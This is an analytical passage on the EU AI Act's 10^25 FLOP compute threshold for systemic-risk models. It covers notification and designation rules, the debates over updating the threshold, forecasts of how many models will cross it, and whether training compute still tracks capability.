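Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer usually learns this before training starts, because it has to reserve chips and money. Erben and colleagues say in one passage that this happens one to three weeks before the main training run, and in another that it happens three to four weeks before. They recommend an early notice when the developer commits the computing power, a fuller one when training ends, and a third when the model is final. The first notice would give officials time to prepare but little information about risk, since there would be no model to test.

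The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can try to avoid these duties by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties remain.

This route could matter more as the threshold gets older. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 may be able to show that it performs far below the best models and so lacks high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. If the Commission readily accepted such arguments, rebuttals would have some of the same effect as raising the threshold, but one model at a time. However, the Act describes successful rebuttals as exceptional, and mid-sized models trained with more than 10^25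 operations were no longer unusual by 2026.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks and how independently it can act;
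- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access, and its number of registered end users.

A model's reach has little to do with how its developer trained it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports on another study for the Joint Research Centre that proposes the number of users as a key indicator of systemic risk and sets out how to measure it. A model trained efficiently, with far fewer than 10^25 operations, could still spread widely, and a compute threshold would miss it.

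The Commission can act on models on either side of the threshold, so the threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above 10^25 operations must show why the duties should not apply, while for a model below it, officials must notice the model, gather evidence and justify a designation. If the threshold were raised, the Commission could still designate models that fell below the new one, but it would have to build the case for each itself.

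### A duty to update with no deadline

Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change the threshold. In the copy of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The word "shall" requires the Commission to update the threshold, but "when necessary" lets it decide when an update is needed. The Article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but does not specify whether either should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware a reason to raise it.

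The European Commission (2025) notes that the Act also requires regular evaluations. Article 112 sets their timetable but does not schedule a specific review of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would be about 2,600 times larger in August 2029 than when the negotiators chose the threshold.

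### Numbers in the Commission's guidelines

In July 2025, the Commission set further numbers in non-binding guidelines on which companies the chapter covers. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that such a model would be "indicatively considered general purpose AI", so the number is a guide that other evidence can override. A model that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, even if its training used far more compute, because it produces none of these outputs.

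Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Many small companies can afford to train such a model, but below 10^25 operations they normally have only the basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

According to the Act's preamble, the computation counted towards the 10^25 threshold includes work meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, and allow exclusions only under clear criteria. They warn that each detailed rule gives developers a reason to design their training around it. Exclusions also make compute harder to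 measure, because records of chip use may not separate two processes that run on the same chip.

A provider can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the model's parameters and training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders guess some of the inputs, the hardware and parameter estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. That could put a model near 10^25 on either side of the threshold, so the study recommends that providers report both estimates and that officials investigate large differences. Officials could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

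Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own, and the guidelines explain when this makes them providers. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the forecast behind the rule: the Commission's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties.

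A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original developer used. If the original model has systemic risk, the company then uses a third of 10^25 operations as its threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

| Amount of compute | What happens above it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose if it also meets the output condition | The Commission revises its guidelines |
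| 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| One third of the original model's compute | A company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one | Grows with the original model |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | The same, if the original has systemic risk and its compute is unknown | Follows the 10^25 threshold |

The one-third rule allows larger modifications to models trained with more compute, but the substitute for models whose training compute is unknown depends on a fixed number. Meta disclosed the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so a company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider. If Meta had kept the figure secret, the limit would be about a quarter of that. The gap between the two limits will grow as developers train models with more compute, unless the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold.

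In 2026 the AI Office added a page of answers on general-purpose models. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the page covers how the compute threshold relates to systemic risk and who counts as a provider. The numbers in the 2025 guidelines appear to be unchanged.

### The requests for an update

On 20 January 2025, the French government sent the Commission a list of proposals for simplifying EU rules. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, report that the government wanted the threshold and the related criteria and indicators updated by 2 August, when the duties would begin. The same document called for a pause in new legislation, but the Commission could have changed the threshold by delegated act without breaking that pause. The timetable was tight but feasible, since Parliament and the Council would have had three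 months to object and the Commission would therefore have had to adopt the change by early May.

At the start of August 2025, the threshold was still 10^25 operations. A few days earlier, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, had reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, but only for exceptional cases.

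The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify digital law. It published those plans in November 2025 as the Digital Omnibus, which left the threshold unchanged. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold". The complaint was partly misdirected, because the Commission could change the number without the Omnibus.

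The Commission's priorities for 2026 were unclear. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Both accounts could be right if officials meant to review the number but postpone work on the other criteria. A review would not commit the Commission to changing the threshold, and in April *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon cross the threshold.

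The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts had been appointed on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties began. Its work includes advising on how to classify models and, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model below the threshold. Until June, the Commission could designate such a model only on its own initiative. The panel does not appear to have published advice on the 10^25 threshold, and no designation or successful rebuttal has been publicly confirmed.

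Enforcement began while the 10^25 threshold was still in dispute. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate information about their training data. Those transparency duties also apply to general-purpose models below the threshold, so a large part of the early enforcement did not depend on it.

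In September, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel was still calling for the threshold to be re-examined. In an interview carried by the Taiwanese outlet UDN (2026), he said that hundreds of models would cross the threshold in the next few years and that nobody yet knew how the AI Office would supervise them.

Uuk argues that the Act's history shows regulation adapting to technology. Lawmakers changed the bill as general-purpose models developed, and they left many detailed duties to a code of practice that would be easier to revise. The threshold is weaker evidence for his view. Lawmakers gave the Commission the power to update it quickly, but nearly two years after France's request, the Commission does not appear to have used that power.

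### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risk. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials can examine each properly.

A threshold chosen to capture a certain number of models reflects what regulators can handle as well as what is dangerous. If the AI Office hired more evaluators, the same reasoning would support a lower threshold for the same models. The authors acknowledge this, writing that 10^25 may be reasonable if the EU wants to cover more than the leading models, and they ask officials to state what they are trying to achieve. They also admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

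A single increase would soon be outdated, so the study also considers how to keep the threshold current. One option is to set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25, half of the 10^26 that the study recommends. It would change without action by officials, but developers planning a model could not be sure which rules would apply to it. A leading developer could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its compute.

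Another option is a review every six months. At current growth rates, the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in that time, so officials would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. Developers might also time their projects around the reviews. The study leans towards continuous assessment by an expert body, combined with regular reviews. It treats lowering the threshold as a last resort under any of these schemes, because a lower number would bring many older models under the rules. It prefers other tools, such as designation, for capable models trained with little compute.

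### Whether to move the threshold

Legal certainty favors changing the threshold rarely, but it is a weak reason never to raise it. Training runs typically take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, and a developer that starts below the threshold could face unexpected duties if officials lower it before the run ends. Raising it could frustrate a company that has already paid to comply, but wouldn't put anyone in breach of the law. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds so that developers can plan. Such projections would give companies more certainty than the Commission has offered since 2025, when it promised a briefing on its plans and then made no commitment.

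A low threshold can also work as a screening tool if the first duties are light. The Commission can learn which companies are training large models, examine those that look dangerous and leave the others mostly alone. Notification suits this approach because it takes little effort when a developer already tracks its compute. But in the EU's system, the threshold that triggers notification also triggers duties to evaluate models, manage risks and report incidents. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so a fairly small company could face the same duties as Google or OpenAI.

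Improving algorithms are a better argument against raising the threshold. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a run of 10^25 operations in December 2026 could produce a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^26 operations with the methods of December 2023. That is some 13 times the compute used for GPT-4, one of the models that the negotiators meant to cover. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore exempt new models more capable than those that worried the negotiators in 2023. Supporters of an increase can reply that the Act concerns the most advanced models of the day, and that society may have adapted since 2023. Whether society has adapted depends on the capability in question. People may get used to convincing fake text, but help with making a biological weapon remains dangerous even if many models can provide it.

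Industry pressure is a further reason for caution. France and Germany wanted the change partly to help local companies, and the CCIA's members would also benefit if their smaller models no longer carried the extra duties. If the Commission raises the number after such requests, it may find it hard to refuse the next one. But lobbying doesn't make an argument wrong, and the companies don't all want the same thing. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports keeping compute as an imperfect measure for now and adding an optional test based on capabilities. The Commission could reduce the influence of lobbying by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change, such as the number of models covered and the results of their risk evaluations.

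The Act could cover many models and still spare smaller developers if different thresholds triggered different duties. Providers could notify the Commission at 10^25 operations and take on the heavier duties at 10^26, or earlier if officials designated the model. Officials would still learn about models that better methods had made more capable, but not every provider would have to run the full set of evaluations. However, the delegated power covers the thresholds and indicators for classifying a model, not the duties that follow, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to separate notification from the other duties.

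## Forecasts of how many models a threshold would cover, 2024 to 2026

Whether the EU can keep its threshold at 10^25 operations depends partly on how many models cross it, because officials have to supervise every one. In December 2023 the Commission named GPT-4 and, tentatively, Gemini as models above it. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a forecast of how many more would follow, but others soon did.

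In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. He based this on the cost of training. Assuming that a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their top 8-bit speed, he estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. He raised the cost by half to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

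Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had spent that much on its Mistral Large model. Epoch AI puts that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. His wider prediction is harder to score, because he gave no number or date and the EU had not said how many companies it expected. He also left out that a company that can afford to rent the chips still needs researchers and data, and may prefer to adapt someone else's model.

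### From total computing power to a number of models

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) gives a numerical forecast. It starts from the total computing power the world would use for AI and works down to individual models.

Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast that total would grow, using two estimates that disagreed. The training compute of notable models in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean, in a forecast for the AI 2027 scenario project, estimated that all AI computing would grow 3.4 times a year. He expected the computing power of suitable chips to grow 2.25 times a year and the share of it used for AI to grow 1.5 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as the historical one, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1 times a year.

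Next they divided the total among uses. The share for training models that developers release would be 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments, running models for customers, and other work.

They then spread the training compute over models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, and models within one order of magnitude of it accounted for about 90% of the year's training compute. Models between one and two orders of magnitude smaller accounted for 8.6%. Earlier years show a similar pattern, which a short formula describes. If *m* is a model's size as a fraction of the largest, the share of compute that goes to models of size *m* or smaller is:

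A(m) = m^k

When k equals 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest together use a tenth of the compute, which leaves 90% for the bigger ones. Historical values of k lie between about 0.9 and 1.1, and the forecast draws k from that range.

The last input is the largest model's share of the year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, while Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50% and made low values more likely for future years, because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. In each of 1,000 runs, a program then drew models of random sizes until the compute assigned to each size band was used up, and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

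| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under the median forecast, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover more than 20 models by the end of 2026.

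Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023 and comparing the results with the models in the database. In all twelve comparisons, which used fixed thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, the real count fell inside the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence that the future ranges will hold, but the test was fairly easy. In four of the twelve comparisons, the method correctly predicted no models. The method's inputs also came from a period that includes the years tested. There was only one informative comparison for 10^25, in 2023, when four models existed and the range was zero to five. There was none for 10^26 because no such model existed yet.

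The 2024 figure is a somewhat better test because Kumar and Manning did not use 2024 data to fit the general trends, although they did set the size of that year's largest model to match the record. The method gives 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24.

### Why the count speeds up

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. Suppose that k equals 1 and that the largest model uses a share *s* of the year's training compute. A typical model in the top order of magnitude is about 0.32 times the size of the largest. The number of models in that band is therefore roughly:

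N = 0.9 / (0.32 × s) = 2.8 / s

The band holds about 6 models when s is 50% and about 57 when s is 5%. For a given s, the number doesn't depend on the total amount of compute. If computing power doubles while the largest model keeps the same share, the models get bigger, but the number near the top stays the same. This is why, in Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest model covers a nearly constant number of new models each year, with a median of 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028.

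The same reasoning applies to each band further down, so every order of magnitude between a fixed threshold and the largest model adds about 15 models a year. At growth of 4.1 times a year, the largest model moves up by about 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, so each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. The median forecasts for 10^25 roughly fit this pattern, implying about 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total rises by more models each year but grows more slowly than an exponential, nearly doubling in 2025 and increasing by only 41% in 2028.

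This helps an agency plan its staffing. It would need to examine about twice as many new models in 2028 as in 2025, even though the total number of models above the threshold would be almost four times as large.

The growth rate of 4.1 is less certain than the arithmetic. Giving both estimates equal weight raises the median for 10^25 in 2028 from 165 to 195, while relying almost entirely on Dean's lowers it to 150. Later evidence suggests slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is slightly faster than Dean's 2.25 for the chips themselves. But growth of 4.1 times a year also requires AI to take a rapidly growing share of the available chips, which can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. If total compute grew only 2.5 times a year,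 each year would add about six more new models than the year before, instead of nine more.

The forecast is also sensitive to how much compute goes to training and how much goes to smaller models. Kumar and Manning tested each assumption separately, and both tests produced a median of 221 models above 10^25 by 2028. The results are identical for every year and threshold, which is unlikely for two different assumptions, so one set is probably a copying error.

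### Epoch AI's three scenarios

A month later Epoch AI published a forecast that worked in the opposite direction, starting with the largest training run. It estimated that run's size from the developer's spending on the computing cluster, the performance each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It estimated the number and size of other models from the total number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute has varied across models in the past. A program then drew models from the resulting distribution and counted those above a threshold.

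Epoch AI created its scenarios by varying three of the six inputs, as the table shows. The values are for 2030, except in the last two rows, which give the cumulative number of models above 10^26 operations by the start of the year named.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
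| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Above 10^26 by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold each year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop spending more. The aggressive scenario assumes investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

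Epoch AI first checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these models. An early version of its median scenario needed too much, so Epoch lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Even after a similar cut, the aggressive scenario would require around 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, when Epoch expected AI data centres to have about 100 gigawatts in total. Epoch calls this plausible but unlikely.

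But many models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP even if power were short. By 2030, a training run of that size would be small compared with the largest, and most models above the threshold would be far from the frontier. Epoch AI found that the number of models above the threshold by then depends more on how many notable models companies release, and how compute is spread among them, than on how much companies spend on the largest cluster.

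It also tested how well past data would have predicted 2024. Predictions from data up to 2022 missed the number of new models by an average of five across four thresholds, and predictions from data up to 2019 missed by an average of 8.5. An error of five matters much more for a threshold that only a few models have just begun to cross than for one that dozens cross. The test used a simpler extrapolation of training compute than the full forecast did.

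The two forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026 but diverge in 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's is about 10, about 30 and 80. The difference comes partly from the faster growth of the largest run in Epoch AI's forecast, and partly from the number of smaller models in each. Kumar and Manning's calculation puts roughly the same number of models in each order of magnitude of training compute, whereas in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, only 11 of 162 new models are within one order of magnitude of the largest run. Epoch AI's count therefore rises faster once the threshold is far enough below the largest run to include the more numerous mid-sized models.

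The early agreement is not strong confirmation, because both forecasts use the same database. Neither forecast accounts for the effect of regulation on the count, although some developers might keep a model just below a threshold or stay out of the market.

### The count so far

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations. Two exceed 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. As of November 2026, the list included no models from after mid-2025 and described Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as still in training. Readers can therefore use it to check the early part of the forecasts but not the figures for 2026.

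Kumar and Manning's forecast for the 10^25 threshold has been accurate so far. The number of known models above the threshold rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025. Another nine in the second half of the year would have brought it to 42, close to their median of 45. Even with no more, the total would have been within their range of 32 to 64.

The known count for 10^26 is three, including Grok 4, which came out too late for the list. That is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and less than a third of Epoch AI's median. The largest developers may have trained others without disclosing it, but some may also have chosen to stay below 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI reportedly used less for GPT-5. If both are right, OpenAI's main new models of 2025 fell below the threshold.

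The forecasts of 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 for the end of 2026 remain untested. No model above 10^27 was publicly known by September 2026, which fits Kumar and Manning's range of zero to five for the end of the year.

Both counts are approximate. Epoch AI gives a high-precision estimate for only nine of the 33 models and no figure for eight. It includes those eight because they perform well and their developers own enough chips to have trained them with more than 10^25 FLOP. It also names 22 other models that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out.

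Epoch AI estimates some language models' training compute from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the list because of a similar estimate of 1.6 × 10^25.

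The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is even less certain. Epoch AI labels it speculative and suggests a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In its wider database, Epoch AI uses that label for figures that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Grok-3 is the only model on the list with a high-precision estimate above 10^26.

Estimates can also change after a forecaster has used them. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Kumar and Manning cited a count of two models above 10^26. Epoch AI's later list also contains two, but one is Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI seems to have moved one of the earlier two below the threshold.

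Some models are also added to Epoch AI's data late. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks, but others wait for periodic reviews, and a smaller model may qualify as notable only after years of citations. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their main data because it looked incomplete. Missing models matter more as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 operations, but counted only 156 as notable. By 2028 a model of 10^25 operations could be as easy to miss as those were in 2025, so both forecasts probably understate the later totals.

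The count also depends on when a modified model counts as a new one. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, though it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The EU uses a different test, its one-third rule, and more variants could count as new models under it as developers use more compute for training after the first stage.

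A model may also exceed 10^25 operations without falling under EU law, since its developer may not offer it in Europe. Five of the 33 models come from Chinese companies or the Saudi oil company Aramco. The forecasts are also cumulative, so they include any models that developers have since withdrawn. The EU's AI Office may therefore be supervising fewer than 165 models in 2028, even if the estimate of 165 by then is correct.

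### Fewer companies than models

Only 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Having few developers reduces the workload, because a company can reuse much of its security and risk planning from one model to the next, and officials don't have to learn about a new organization each time.

Official figures also suggest a small group. The US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposed reporting rule would cover at most 15 companies. The European Commission has not published a count of developers above 10^25, but its first formal requests for information give a rough idea. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), located in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies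 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

That total includes companies questioned only about copyright and training data, whose models may be below the threshold. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report from October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received the questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures are more likely to be right, because they add up to roughly the Commission's total.

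Her figure of about 10 is close to the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, but the Commission did not say that it had questioned every company above 10^25. Either figure is much higher than the two developers the Commission named in December 2023, so Clark was right that the number would rise. It is less clear that he was right about the size of the increase, because many companies could afford a run of 10^25 operations by 2024, but more than a year later only about a dozen were known to have done one.

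### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning suggest that if the number of covered models becomes a problem, governments should either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or exclude some models. A relative threshold would exclude some automatically. In their example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months, and for the next three months the rules would apply to any new model that was larger or within one order of magnitude of it.

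A regulator that sets a threshold relative to the largest model still has to choose how far below that model to set it. The median forecast is that 6 to 8 new models a year would fall within half an order of magnitude of the largest, and 20 to 24 within one and a half. The regulator could choose the distance based on how many models its staff can handle.

The yearly number would also vary more than the medians suggest. For one order of magnitude in 2028, the 90% range is 7 to 35 models. The actual numbers in the database from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

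A single unusually large model can also move the threshold suddenly. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model at the start of 2025 was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would have been 5 × 10^24. xAI's Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Only 6 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on the list exceed that level. A new model the size of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B would then have fallen below the threshold.

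Ranking models by training compute would make these jumps smaller. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest when released. Under a rule like that, Grok-3 would have pushed only one model out of the top ten. But someone would still have to choose the cutoff, and in April 2025 Epoch AI was using the top five. A regulator would also need reliable compute figures for ten models instead of one.

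Even one reliable figure is hard to get. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current rules rely on developers to report their own compute. Under a fixed threshold, a false report affects whether the rules cover that developer's model. Under a threshold set relative to the largest model, a company that exaggerates that model's size could also free its competitors from regulation.

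*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only the few companies able to train frontier models, each once or twice a year. This keeps the burden on the rest of the industry low, but it assumes that the danger moves with the frontier. On Kumar and Manning's median figures, a threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier would cover about 15 new models in 2028 and leave out about 33 others above 10^25 operations released that year.

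## Training compute as a measure of capability, 2024 to 2026

Counting the models above a threshold is useful only if those are the models that need watching. Both fixed and relative thresholds assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The first assumption fitted the record well in 2023, when the EU and the United States chose their thresholds. Transformer defended thresholds when GPT-4 led the field, and observed that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". By late 2025, OpenAI's best model was probably not among those trained with the most compute.

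### Hooker's criticism and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objects to thresholds on the grounds that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that researchers are bad at forecasting it. As evidence of instability, she cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. She also notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B.

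That comparison overstates her case because it uses parameter counts instead of compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the small model took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, although it has less than a twentieth as many parameters. A threshold could still fall within that fivefold gap, with the worse model above it and the better one below.

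Hooker notes that scaling laws predict a model's loss, whereas its scores on tasks often rise irregularly. Code generation is an exception, improving fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Each data point requires training a whole model, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 points. Lawmakers, however, need precise predictions about particular dangers at several orders of magnitude more compute, and Hooker considers this the kind of extrapolation researchers do worst.

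Heim and Koessler answered her in a revised version of their paper. They accept that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and that none of these correlations is tight. But they think a threshold should only identify models that need a closer look, and that test results should then determine what the developer has to do. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a given concentration before it starts a full risk assessment. The measure used for this first filter doesn't have to track danger exactly, but the developer must be able to calculate it before training. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), also oppose using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

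This is a good defence of the US order, which asked only for reports. It is weaker for the EU's threshold, which also triggers duties to reduce risk, although Heim and Koessler suggest that codes of practice could tie those duties to test results. Even a filter needs some correlation between compute and capability, or it will let dangerous models through. Heim and Koessler therefore had to forecast whether that correlation would last. They expected any weakening to be gradual, and thought that improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. As a precaution, they suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about one order of magnitude.

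### Reasoning models

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 soon tested that forecast. Developers train reasoning models such as o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem. These models perform better when they get more of this training and when they use more computation to answer.

Before 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new methods for later training let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once required $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training would now require $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because the data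 are limited and the effect varies between benchmarks.

By this estimate, Heim and Koessler were wrong about the pace of change but roughly right about its size. The change was tenfold, which the margin they suggested would just have covered. Successive GPT generations used to differ by more than that, with a hundredfold increase in compute from one to the next.

Users can gain more by giving the finished model extra time to think. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

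effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

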